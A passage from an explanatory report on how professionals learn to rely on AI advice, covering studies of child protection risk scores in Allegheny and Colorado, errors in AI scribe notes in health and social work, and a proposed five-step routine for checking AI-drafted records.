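People who practise without feedback may learn to rely on the wrong clue. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged the prices of used cars with an AI that based separate assessments on different kinds of data. Participants found it reassuring when the assessments agreed, but the researchers had set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not they did. Participants never learned the outcomes, so they couldn't discover that agreement didn't make the AI more likely to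 be right. A social worker who gets scores for years but rarely hears what happened to the families is in a similar position.

### What 185 medical students did with a chatbot

The 2026 exercise described in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* had no comparison group, which makes the effect of practice hard to judge. After a lecture on AI, 185 students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted the chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and didn't change for 94.

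Students in both groups that changed their rankings rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. The researchers concluded that students did not appear to distinguish helpful from harmful influence reliably. The ratings alone are weak evidence for this, because a student misled by the chatbot would be right to call it influential. The fact that 26 students submitted a worse ranking than their first is stronger evidence.

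The study had no control group, so it is unclear what the lecture or the chatbot contributed. Some students would have changed their rankings on a second look anyway. The students who did worst at first gained the most, which could be because the AI helped them or because they had been unlucky the first time. The study also didn't include a later case to test whether the exercise had taught students to handle AI advice better. The researchers recommend following such practice with a debriefing led by teaching staff, which sounds sensible but is also untested.

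*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) shows how much people can improve without being taught. The researchers randomly assigned 605 online participants to an interactive tutorial about AI, a static version of the same tutorial, or no tutorial. On one topic, how datasets reflect the assumptions of the people who make them, the average score rose from 0.53 to 0.67 with the interactive tutorial and from 0.46 to 0.58 with no tutorial. Across all four topics, after adjusting for starting scores, neither comparison group scored significantly lower than the interactive group. Scores on questions about LLMs fell somewhat in all three groups.

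A randomised trial with 111 medical students had less encouraging results than the chatbot exercise. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The students were not reliably more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so they would have needed a trainer, rather than their own sense of certainty, to tell them when the AI had misled them.

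### Practice with working professionals

Reviewers have begun to recommend seeded errors, mistakes that trainers place in AI output to see whether people catch them. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, suggests simulations with intentionally wrong AI recommendations, and also suggests making an independent assessment before looking at the AI's. No trial seems to have tested whether such simulations make practising clinicians or social workers better at rejecting wrong advice. The recent studies of people training on the job or for it measured other outcomes.

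The largest study is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), which covers 39,849 patient visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. An LLM reviewed clinicians' work during visits and gave a red alert when it found a serious problem. Among clinicians who could see the alerts, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study. These clinicians apparently learned to avoid the problems before the tool pointed them out. They also made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without the tool.

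That is good evidence that professionals can learn from an AI's feedback in ordinary work. But a red alert reflects the AI's judgement, so a fall in alerts means that clinicians increasingly acted in line with that judgement. The lower error rates suggest that this was mostly an improvement. The fall in alerts doesn't show whether clinicians also became better at recognising a mistaken alert.

A smaller study tried to stop trainees from deferring to AI feedback. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students on a graduate psychotherapy course practised simulated conversations and then reflected on them. In the pilot, some students had treated the AI's feedback as authoritative, so the designers put the AI's suggested reply beside the student's own and had them compare the two. Students tended to combine the replies instead of accepting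 the AI's wholesale. This looks like a useful habit for anyone who edits AI drafts, but the researchers hadn't planted any bad suggestions, and adding parts of a bad suggestion to a good reply can make the reply worse.

Hospitals could also have clinicians practise on real AI failures. Doctors already hold morbidity and mortality meetings to learn from deaths and complications, and *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a version for AI failures. The researchers tried it on five cases from LLMs that had been instructed to list alternative diagnoses and name any missing information. Reviewing such cases would at least show clinicians that LLMs can fail even when given sensible instructions. Five cases are enough to try out the format, but too few to show whether people who attend the meetings later catch more errors.

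### From students and online volunteers to practitioners

The Berlin group's main lesson, that people learn to watch for the kinds of failure they have met, probably applies well beyond spacecraft, but the size of the effect may not carry over, partly because novices and experienced workers tend to start with different faults. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged whether tutors had praised pupils appropriately. Those without tutoring experience followed more of the AI's wrong suggestions than experienced tutors did, but they rejected fewer of its right ones and were more accurate overall. Similarly, in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among student radiographers and 4.3% among qualified ones, who also trusted the AI less.

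Practising mainly on cases where the AI was wrong could help newly qualified workers but make experienced ones worse at judging when to disagree with it. The risk is greatest in child protection, where experienced workers already discount many scores. They may learn more from cases where they would have ignored a correct score.

A second difference is that the engineering students could already diagnose every fault by hand, so a reminder to check was useful to them. A trainee who can't yet assess a referral without the score has nothing to check it against. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, distinguishes how well people perform with AI from how well they perform unaided after using it. A trainee may perform well with the AI because the tool is good, but learn little that would help her catch its mistakes.

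It is also unclear how long the effect of practice lasts. In the longer of the two Berlin experiments, students worked with the aid for two hours at most. A child protection worker may use a tool for months before learning that it was wrong about a case.

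## How do child protection workers use risk scores?

Agencies in Pennsylvania and Colorado have given child protection workers risk scores for years, so researchers have been able to study how workers use them in real cases. Workers are generally more likely to set a score aside than to follow it blindly, which looks like under-reliance but isn't always a mistake.

### A decision in about twelve minutes

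A hotline worker writes down what a teacher, doctor or relative has reported, and the agency decides whether to investigate. (Some reports leave no choice. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever an allegation meets its definition of abuse, so screeners in Allegheny County mostly exercise judgement over neglect.)

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that teams in Douglas County, Colorado, spent about 12 minutes deciding on each report. They took three minutes to go over the family's past, four and a half to read the report and just under three to discuss it. Reviews ranged from one minute to 40. Callers often didn't know important facts, and some were parents in the middle of a divorce, whose word the teams had reason to doubt.

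A child the agency passes over may be badly hurt, while a needless investigation burdens a family and often stigmatizes it, as Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) point out in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. Agencies also can't investigate every report. Allegheny investigates about 45% of the reports over which it has discretion, and the county in Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial investigates about 30%.

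### When Allegheny County's scores were wrong

When Allegheny's tool went live in August 2016, some of its database queries returned zero instead of a family's real history, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. Nobody noticed for some time. Most of the errors were small, but a few were very large.

It would be unethical to give child protection workers false scores on purpose, so the accident that did this is valuable to researchers. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the score each family should have had and compared it with the one the screener saw. They excluded reports that the county had to investigate anyway and families with an open investigation, which left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

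If the county's tool put a child's risk of removal at 18 or more out of 20, it flagged the report as a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Should have had the mandatory flag, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Should have had the mandatory flag, after launch | 71% |
| Had the flag on screen | 66% |
| Had the flag on screen by mistake | 57% |
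| Score of 11–15 on screen, but the true score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 on screen, and the true score was the same or lower | About 30% |

The workers were good at spotting families whose displayed scores were too low. They chose to investigate the highest-risk families about as often when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct. The investigators who visited these families never saw the scores, but they tended to agree with the workers. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose true score was higher, compared with 15% of the others.

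The workers had more difficulty with scores that were too high. They were less likely to investigate an overestimated family only when the displayed score was in the top band. In automation bias terms, they avoided omission errors well but commission errors less clearly.

This may not reflect skilled use of the tool. A screener who never looked at the score would also have investigated high-risk families at the same rate whatever the screen showed, because the families' records were still available. De-Arteaga and colleagues can rule out that every screener ignored the scores, since decisions moved closer to them after the launch. But the supervisor rule could account for much of that movement among the highest-risk families. The results do show that the scores influenced decisions but did not fully determine them.

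The 57% in the table isn't an over-reliance rate either. A family that should have scored 17 may well need a visit, even if the mandatory flag was a mistake. It's also impossible to say how often screeners would have investigated similar families without the flag, because the fault can't be recreated for reports from before the launch. And the "true" score is only the score the model should have produced, which may still have been a poor forecast for that child.

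De-Arteaga and colleagues think the families were protected because screeners could look at the raw records themselves and had learned to do the job before there was a score. They suggest that training may need to teach workers who joined later to read the records, because those workers might not have the same habit.

### What the screeners knew about their tool

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine Allegheny call screeners and four supervisors. Their observations support the idea that workers caught errors by checking the score against other information. In one case, workers overrode a score that seemed high mainly because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. They were also wary of high scores for families with many past reports, because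 separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly.

Yet the workers had little chance to learn how the tool worked. They remembered being taught, years earlier, how to run it and view the score. The county published detailed documents about the model for the public but deliberately told its staff very little. Designers and managers feared that workers who understood the model would adjust the data to get the score they wanted.

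The workers taught themselves how the tool behaved by betting on a score before running it and discussing the scores that surprised them. They got much right, including that past reports raise the score. But many also believed that adding people to a report raises the score, when a larger number of children lowers it. One screener was sure that the current allegation made no difference, then added new allegations to a case and saw the score rise. The model had used broad categories of allegation since 2018. A supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data. Experiences like this led some workers to think the tool was unreliable.

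Workers also followed scores they didn't believe. Analysts held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory flags, and each override required a written explanation. One supervisor said "someone's watching" to check that they assigned most of the flagged cases. Some workers admitted recommending investigations against their own judgement. A researcher who counted only decisions would have mistaken this for trust in the tool.

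Workers' own accounts of how they use the scores can also be wrong. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch to recommending an investigation after seeing a score that was high but below the mandatory level.

### Two changed decisions in Douglas County

Much of the evidence on how workers discuss risk scores comes from Douglas County, where the agency videotaped its screening meetings soon after introducing a scoring tool. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports. Only some teams, chosen at random, could see the score. They were supposed to discuss the report first, then look at the score and consider it in their final decision.

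When the score matched what the team already thought, the workers said it made sense and moved on to the next family without questioning it. Such agreement can give false reassurance, because a model and a team that both rely on the family's history can be misled by it in the same way.

Workers paid little attention to scores in the middle of the scale. After one difficult discussion, a team looked up the score, found an 8 and learned nothing from it. Another worker called a 12 "very neutral" and didn't know what it meant. The complaint is partly fair, because the predicted chance of removal varied only moderately in the middle of the scale. But a 12 meant much less than an even chance of removal. Even a score of 20 meant a 35% chance in Douglas County, and every score below 9 meant less than 5%. The screen showed these percentages, but the teams discussed only the 1–20 score.

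Workers talked most about scores they disagreed with, mainly to explain why the score was wrong. Some of their reasons were good. In one case, where a child had been hurt in a fight with her mother, a worker pointed out that the tool couldn't read the new report, so the score would have been 1 without the family's earlier records. Other reasons were guesses. Workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the Douglas tool didn't use criminal records, so a worker who dismissed a high score as the result of an old conviction would be wrong about its cause.

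A high score changed a team's decision only twice. In one case, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, one worker argued that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the agency already had an open report on the child. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that report. Two changes is not many, but it is a larger share than 2 out of 207, because only some of the 207 reports went to teams that could see a score.

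Both changes were towards investigating. According to Eiermann and colleagues, a larger randomised trial of the same tool by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025) similarly found that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk families but no more likely to leave low-risk ones alone. This is understandable, because a high score that a worker wrongly ignored stays on file and can be used against her, while a low score is little defence if a child dies.

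Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether families with higher scores were investigated more often, and found no association (p = 0.72). But the test is weak, because its standard error means that a family scoring ten points higher could have had anywhere from roughly 60% lower to 80% higher odds of an investigation. The recordings also come from one county in the tool's early days, and the workers knew that researchers would watch them.

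The Douglas tool didn't advise anyone to investigate, so deciding not to investigate a child with a high score isn't necessarily under-reliance. A team can accept that a child has a 35% chance of removal and still reasonably decide that a new complaint about small pieces of soap doesn't justify a visit. A team in Douglas County made a similar decision about a child with a score of 19. Researchers have to look at what happens to the children to find out whether teams use a score well.

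### Fewer injuries without following the score

In a larger Colorado county, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to one of two groups. The screening team had access to risk scores for only one group. A child who was reported again stayed in the same group. Before the trial, workers went through the examples described earlier, which taught them not to decide on the score alone. Using the tool was optional, but teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the decisions for which they had one.

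The main results come from hospital records, which child protection workers don't control:

| Outcome | Without the score | Effect of making the score available | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits for injury, per 100 children | 16.6 | 3.4 fewer (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Harm index (average set to 0) | 0 | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index | 1.5% | 0.9 percentage points lower (−60%) | 0.004 |

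The harm index combines six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, including injuries, exposure to drugs or alcohol, and emergencies that proper care could have prevented. Most reported children never suffer serious harm, so a drop of 0.05 standard deviations matters more than its size suggests. Even children whom the agency removed during the trial scored only 0.46 standard deviations worse on the index than the rest.

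These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The 95% confidence interval for injuries runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. Grimon and Mills specified the six components of the index in advance, but not the index itself or the analysis of the worst 1%. Other ways of combining the six gave similar answers, though the least favourable had a p-value of 0.100. All six components moved in the right direction, and a separate source also supports the results. When teams had the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

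Teams with the tool didn't investigate more families than teams without it, and they didn't investigate high-scoring families more often. In both groups, the investigation rate barely changed with the score, much as in Douglas County. But the children whom teams with the tool chose not to investigate later came to less harm than the equivalent children in the other group, by 0.06 standard deviations. These teams must have been choosing better among families with similar scores. Anyone who judged them by how often they agreed with the score would have wrongly concluded that they ignored it.

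### Did the score change what teams paid attention to?

Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarizing a family's history. Before, team members had to search old records to work out how worrying that history was. With the score, they could focus more on things the model couldn't take into account, above all the new allegation.

Suppose two families both score 17. The first has a long history and a new complaint much like the previous five, which the agency has already looked into. In the second, the mother's new partner moved in last month. A team can't use the score to choose between them, but a team that has spent less time reconstructing the history may be quicker to ask what has changed and send its investigator to the second family.

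The teams' notes offer some support for this. When a score was available, the notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about timing, such as "new" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). The reduction in harm was also concentrated in the harder cases, including those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

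This is suggestive at best, because the changes in wording are small and Grimon and Mills chose the words themselves. Their list for timing includes "prior" and "previous", which people might well use when talking about the score itself. They also can't rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about the family's history. However, for 11% of the children assigned to have a score, the team tried to look it up and couldn't. Those children did no better than the control group, which counts against the idea that a reminder alone was enough.

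Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this would not have led to less harm than letting teams decide how to use the score. Requiring teams to investigate every child with a score of 20 would also have added little. Among top-scoring children whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool, but only about 0.1 above with it, so teams using the tool had already found most of the children whom such a rule would have caught.

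### How much credit does training deserve?

The three counties trained their workers differently, but they also differed in much else.

| | Allegheny County | Douglas County | County in the Colorado trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | How to run the tool and view the score | Three hours, including that the score uses only past records and doesn't require any action | Examples of why the score can't settle a case |
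| Who decides | A screener recommends and a supervisor decides | A team, by consensus | A team of about five, unanimously |
| When they see the score | Before the recommendation | After the team has formed a view | After the team has heard the allegation, before it deliberates |
| Pressure from managers | Approval and written reasons for overriding the highest scores, plus monthly reviews | An instruction to consider the score | Encouragement to look at it, with no penalty for not doing so |
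| What researchers saw | Decisions moved towards the scores, sometimes against workers' judgement | Two changed decisions | Similar numbers of investigations, fewer injuries |

The two Colorado trials did not randomise training and, like the Lahore trial, had no untrained group, so they cannot measure the effect of training. The 21% fall in injuries is therefore the effect of giving the score to people who had already been trained.

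The transcripts show that after three hours of training, some Douglas workers still didn't know which records the score used or what it meant, though usually one person in the room could explain it. Others admitted that they hadn't read the materials, and one compared them to academic papers, where you read only the introduction, results and discussion.

Workers in the trial county had clearly learned that the score ignores the current report, and they mentioned it repeatedly. Their training covered this, but people may also arrive at the objection by themselves. Several Allegheny workers said much the same about their own tool after almost no training, though by then it was only partly true. Workers seem to need trainers to explain how far the objection applies to the tool they use. At the end of the trial, supervisors in the county still remembered that the tool summarised a family's history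 and didn't cover every kind of future risk.

When teams see the score may matter as much as their training. Douglas teams had already decided when they opened the score, and they then defended their decision. Teams in the trial county saw it before deciding. Discussion could also help, since one colleague's doubts were enough to reopen the case of the child with the cuts. But the three counties differed in at least five ways, so no one can say which differences mattered. Grimon and Mills found signs that fairness improved more with larger teams, but team size wasn't randomly assigned.

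The benefits may also fade. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, teams could see scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. They conclude that the tool led to somewhat fewer investigations of low-risk families, and that this effect weakened over time even as teams consulted the tool more. Their evidence is shaky, as they partly acknowledge. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average scores were the same, and unreliable time records make it hard to tell how much the morning and afternoon teams differed before the launch.

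If workers lose interest in a score, managers may want to press them to use it. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could make investigation the default for high scores and ask teams to justify exceptions. In Allegheny, which had such a rule, workers came to see the explanations as a chore and sometimes complied just to avoid them. But the rule may also have reduced racial disparities.

### Is the score unfair however well people read it?

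Some critics think training is beside the point because the models' target and data are unfair, so even a worker who understands the score perfectly is reading an unfair forecast. Predicting removal brings in the label bias described earlier, and poorer families leave more records for a model to learn from because they use more public services. A supervisor in Allegheny told Kawakami and colleagues that the computer has no basis for scoring a family that has never claimed public assistance. (The county had in fact taken welfare records out of the model in 2018, but it still used behavioural health and court records.) A screener added that the agency's involvement raises the risk of removal, since no one else can remove a child.

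The usual reply to criticism of risk scores is to compare them with decisions made without them. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared almost 80,000 Allegheny reports from before and after the tool was introduced. About half involved a Black child, in a county where 13.5% of people are Black. Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. The gap was still 6 points among families who would have had the same score, so screeners were not neutral without the algorithm.

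After the tool's launch, the gap between Black and White families shrank by about 3 percentage points for investigations and by about 1.7 points, or 48%, for removals within three months. For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues could also compare these reports with abuse reports, which the tool couldn't affect because the county always investigates them, and the result was similar. They had no such comparison for investigations, so they have to assume that nothing else changed the gap at the time. The trends before the launch were consistent with that assumption.

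De-Arteaga and colleagues had earlier found no significant change in racial disparities in the same county, but they had less than 18 months of data from after the launch. In their data, investigations of families who should have had the mandatory flag rose for both groups, and slightly more for White children. Rittenhouse and colleagues likewise found the effect mainly among high-risk reports, where investigation was the default. The gap may therefore have narrowed more because the same rule applied to every family than because workers interpreted the scores skillfully.

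The Colorado trial's findings on race are similar but rest on very few children, only about 170 of whom were Black. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than a non-Black child with a similar score. With the tool, this difference almost disappeared, but some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by half or more, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but this came from a software error.

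This evidence answers one version of the fairness objection quite well. Adding a score to the existing system doesn't seem to have widened racial gaps in either place, and probably narrowed them in Allegheny. (The evidence isn't wholly independent of the tools' makers. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado trial's tool and, with Putnam-Hornstein, leads a research programme on such models.)

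Rittenhouse and colleagues report that missed cases and needless investigations both fell for Black and White children, but they define these by whether a removal followed, so their result doesn't answer the objection to using removal as a measure of harm. The link between scores and hospital admissions in Colorado, mentioned earlier, answers it better because it doesn't depend on removals.

A smaller racial gap also doesn't settle whether poor families get too much attention. Grimon and Mills estimate that investigating strictly by score would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than workers chose on their own, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. The teams avoided this by not following the score, and a team trained to defer to it could have made the system less fair. This is a strong argument for leaving workers free to disagree with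 the score and for teaching them what it leaves out.

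## How should practitioners check notes written by AI?

Allegheny's screeners could catch a wrong score because they could still read the family's records. An AI scribe records and transcribes a conversation, then drafts a note or report that becomes the record. If the social worker who was in the room misses an invented sentence, a colleague or judge who reads it later has little chance of knowing that nobody said it.

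These tools have spread quickly. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 UK local authorities were using one of them in 2025. The health service in England uses 27 different scribes, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### From conversation to record

*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes tools that record an assessment meeting, transcribe it and summarise it into a standard template. Each step can add errors, which later steps carry forward.

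| Step | What the tool does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Captures the sound | Anything silent is missing, such as a bruise or an empty fridge |
| Transcript | Turns the sound into text and labels the speakers | Misheard words, the wrong speaker, text that nobody spoke |
| Summary | Selects what seems relevant and rewrites it, using an LLM | Omissions, wrong inferences, invented statements, irrelevant chat |
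| Template | Sorts the summary under the headings of a form | Facts under the wrong heading |

A manager in Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council that uses an AI scribe across its social work service, calls the tool a Dictaphone and a typist. That fairly describes how it records and transcribes a conversation, but not how it writes the record. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that a transcript only has to be faithful to what people said, while writing a record means judging what is relevant and what to leave out.

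Stanciuc describes several errors that Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, collected. One patient heard that they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage. The test result had read "null demyelination", but the scribe had dropped the first word. Another scribe replaced a drug with one with a similar name. A third wrote that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

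How a worker can find an error depends on the step at which it arose. If the LLM dropped "null" while summarising, the worker can find the mistake by comparing the note with the transcript. If the word was already missing from the transcript, the two will match, and the worker can find the mistake only by checking the recording. New York University warns its researchers that transcription tools sometimes add text that isn't in the audio or attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. The tools can also perform worse for people with strong accents, speech impediments or English as a second language, so these clients' transcripts need more checking against the audio.

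### What social workers found in their drafts

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published the main study of AI scribes in social work, *Scribe and Prejudice*, in February 2026. The study draws on 39 interviews across 17 councils in England and Scotland. Most were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with senior managers and technical experts, as co-author Oliver Bruff explained in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care.

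Most of the social workers were enthusiastic, but even some of the keenest had seen errors. In the most serious example, a draft indicated that a client had suicidal ideation, though the client had "at no point" talked about it, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. The social worker noticed the error and removed it. Other mistakes reached the official record, and one interviewee had seen wrong names in a child's file, and a passage about somebody's cat. Several disliked the drafts' formal, academic language, and one called the way her tool referred to children "horrific".

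The interviewees disagreed about how much checking a draft needs. Some spent about two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system. Others checked the draft line by line, and a few took so long that the tool saved them no time. CASCAIDr (2026), an adult social care advice organisation, mentions hour-long checks in its summary of the study, and Parker, who works at the institute, says some took hours.

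Interviews like these are good evidence that such errors happen and that some get into official records, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Suppose 30 of the interviewees had each used a scribe for 100 notes, and one reported a single invented reference to suicidal ideation. That would be one case in 3,000 notes, but people can only report the errors they noticed, so the true rate could be several times higher.

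There is a hint of this in the interviews. Nobody said that errors had slipped through their own checks, but some had seen errors in colleagues' records. The interviewees may have been unusually careful, but it seems at least as likely that they had missed errors without knowing it. Most of their councils couldn't have told them, because the councils mainly measured time saved.

### How often are drafts wrong?

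Health researchers have counted errors in AI drafts, and their results look contradictory. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that uses video as well as sound and got 46 of 2,160 items (about 2%) wrong in simulated medication histories. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) reports on a prototype that summarised 40 real conversations in Austrian nursing homes. Every summary contained something useful, but the summaries also included inaccurate or irrelevant material.

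Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. A 2% error rate per item, like a rate of hallucinations per sentence, could still mean that about half of all 40-item notes contain a mistake. Koeszegi also counted irrelevant material, and real conversations go off topic more than simulated ones.

The mix of errors varies too. In the evaluation by Asgari and colleagues described earlier, omissions were more than twice as common as hallucinations. In the medication histories, 36 of the 46 errors were wrong entries and 10 were missing ones. The wrong entries included nine dates of birth and a prawn allergy that the scribe recorded as no known allergies. A medication history has fixed fields, which probably makes omissions less common. A social work note is more open-ended, so omissions may be the bigger danger there. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy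 of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of six products for primary care, found omissions with all six but no errors in names or numbers. Another service's list of common errors may therefore not apply to a practitioner's own tool.

Many error counts also rely on the people who are supposed to catch the errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024, and physicians rated 356 of those notes for errors. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited random notes themselves and found that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent. A clinician who overlooks an error when signing a note may well overlook it again in an audit, so self-audits probably undercount errors.

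### Do clinicians catch the errors?

The closest evidence comes from AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, where a missed error goes straight to the patient. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reports that 7% of GPT-4's replies in a 2024 study were unsafe if left unedited. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending.

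Clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes don't always correct errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians often changed names, doses and details of tests, but they also turned paragraphs into lists and moved text between sections. Researchers who measure only how much of the text changed can't distinguish a corrected dose from a new bullet point. Even a heavily edited note can still contain a dangerous error.

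Only drafts with seeded errors can show what share of mistakes people catch, and none of the studies of notes and messages described here used them, which leaves a serious gap. At the hallucination rate Asgari and colleagues found, 100 notes of 30 sentences would contain about 44 hallucinations. A worker who caught nine in ten would leave about 4 in the records, while one who caught half would leave 22. (That rate comes from 18 experimental configurations, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, so a particular product could do much better or worse.)

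### Why proofreading isn't enough

Proofreading can miss an LLM's mistakes because they usually read well. People who start from a finished draft also tend to check whether each sentence is acceptable rather than consider what the note should contain, so the draft shapes the final text even when they change a lot of it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies to patients. Physicians with access to AI drafts made substantive edits but kept some of the pleasantries, and their replies were significantly longer. In a social work file, the draft's emphasis could survive editing. If a draft opens with a mother's missed appointments, the final note may too, even if her reasons for missing them mattered more.

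Practitioners can't find omissions by proofreading alone. If a client says that her brother keeps her bank card and the draft leaves this out, the remaining sentences may all be correct. The worker will notice the omission only by remembering the remark or going back to the recording.

A worker's memory of a visit also fades with time. If she makes four visits on Monday and opens the drafts on Thursday, she will have forgotten some of what people said, and can easily accept a plausible draft's version instead. Some of the Berlin students misremembered data they had opened themselves, but they were reading gauges, and it is an open question how much a delay harms the checking of AI notes.

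### A checking routine

The errors above suggest a five-step routine. There is fairly good evidence for what to check, but much less evidence that checking this way works.

1. Write down the key facts before opening the draft. These include who was present, what the worker saw, any risk that someone disclosed or denied, and what people agreed to do. A few lines straight after the visit are enough. This step rests mainly on judgement, though it fits the experiments in which wrong advice led people away from answers they would otherwise have given.
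2. Compare the riskiest details with the recording. The worker should listen again to the passages behind every statement about risk, every important "no" or "never", and all names, doses and quotations. There is direct evidence that scribes get many of these details wrong, but not of how many errors this check catches.
3. Look for what is missing. The worker goes through her own list and ticks off each point that appears in the draft. Studies have repeatedly found omissions, but using a list to find them is a matter of judgement.
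4. Separate what people said from what someone inferred. Each important statement should be recognisable as something a person said, something the worker saw or something the worker concluded. The worker should delete any conclusion that only the tool drew, unless she has her own grounds for it. Koeszegi found incorrect inferences in the nursing home summaries, so the problem is real, but this way of sorting statements comes from judgement.
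5. Record the corrections. The physicians in the 2024 pilot classed errors as accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations or bias, and scored the potential harm of each from 0 to 5. Their pilot shows that such a form is workable. It is a matter of judgement that a log of errors will help colleagues know what to look for.

The worker has to do the second step while the recording still exists, so a service that deletes audio quickly needs its staff to check notes promptly.

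### A flawed note and its correction

Suppose a social worker visits Ms Lowe and her seven-year-old son, Leo. Ms Lowe says she sleeps badly and some days can't see how she will get through the week, but that she has never thought of hurting herself. She takes 50 mg of sertraline, an antidepressant. Leo says he doesn't like it when Uncle Dean shouts. The worker promises to phone Leo's school by Friday, and notices that Leo sleeps on a mattress on the floor, though nobody mentions it.

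The scribe produces this draft: "Ms Lowe reports poor sleep and thoughts of self-harm. She takes 150 mg of sertraline. Leo is frightened of his father, who shouts. The home is suitable for Leo's needs."

| Problem in the draft | How the worker finds it | Corrected note |
|---|---|---|
| "Thoughts of self-harm" reverses what she said | Recording (step 2) | Ms Lowe said she sleeps badly and some days can't see how she will get through the week. She said she has never thought of hurting herself. |
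| Wrong dose | Recording (step 2) | She takes 50 mg of sertraline. |
| Wrong man, and "frightened" is an inference | Recording (steps 2 and 4) | Leo said he doesn't like it when "Uncle Dean" shouts. I don't yet know who Dean is or how often he visits. |
| Nobody said the home was suitable | Recording and her own list (steps 3 and 4) | I saw that Leo sleeps on a mattress on the floor. |
| The promised call is missing | Her own list (step 3) | I will phone Leo's school by Friday. |

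Proofreading would not catch the draft's errors, which could lead a colleague to make an unnecessary crisis referral and to question Leo's father about the shouting, while nobody asks about Dean. The worker could correct most of them from the recording, but the recording doesn't mention the mattress, which is in the note only because she wrote it down. She would finish by logging the errors (step 5), starting with the false statement about self-harm.

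### Is the checking worth the time?

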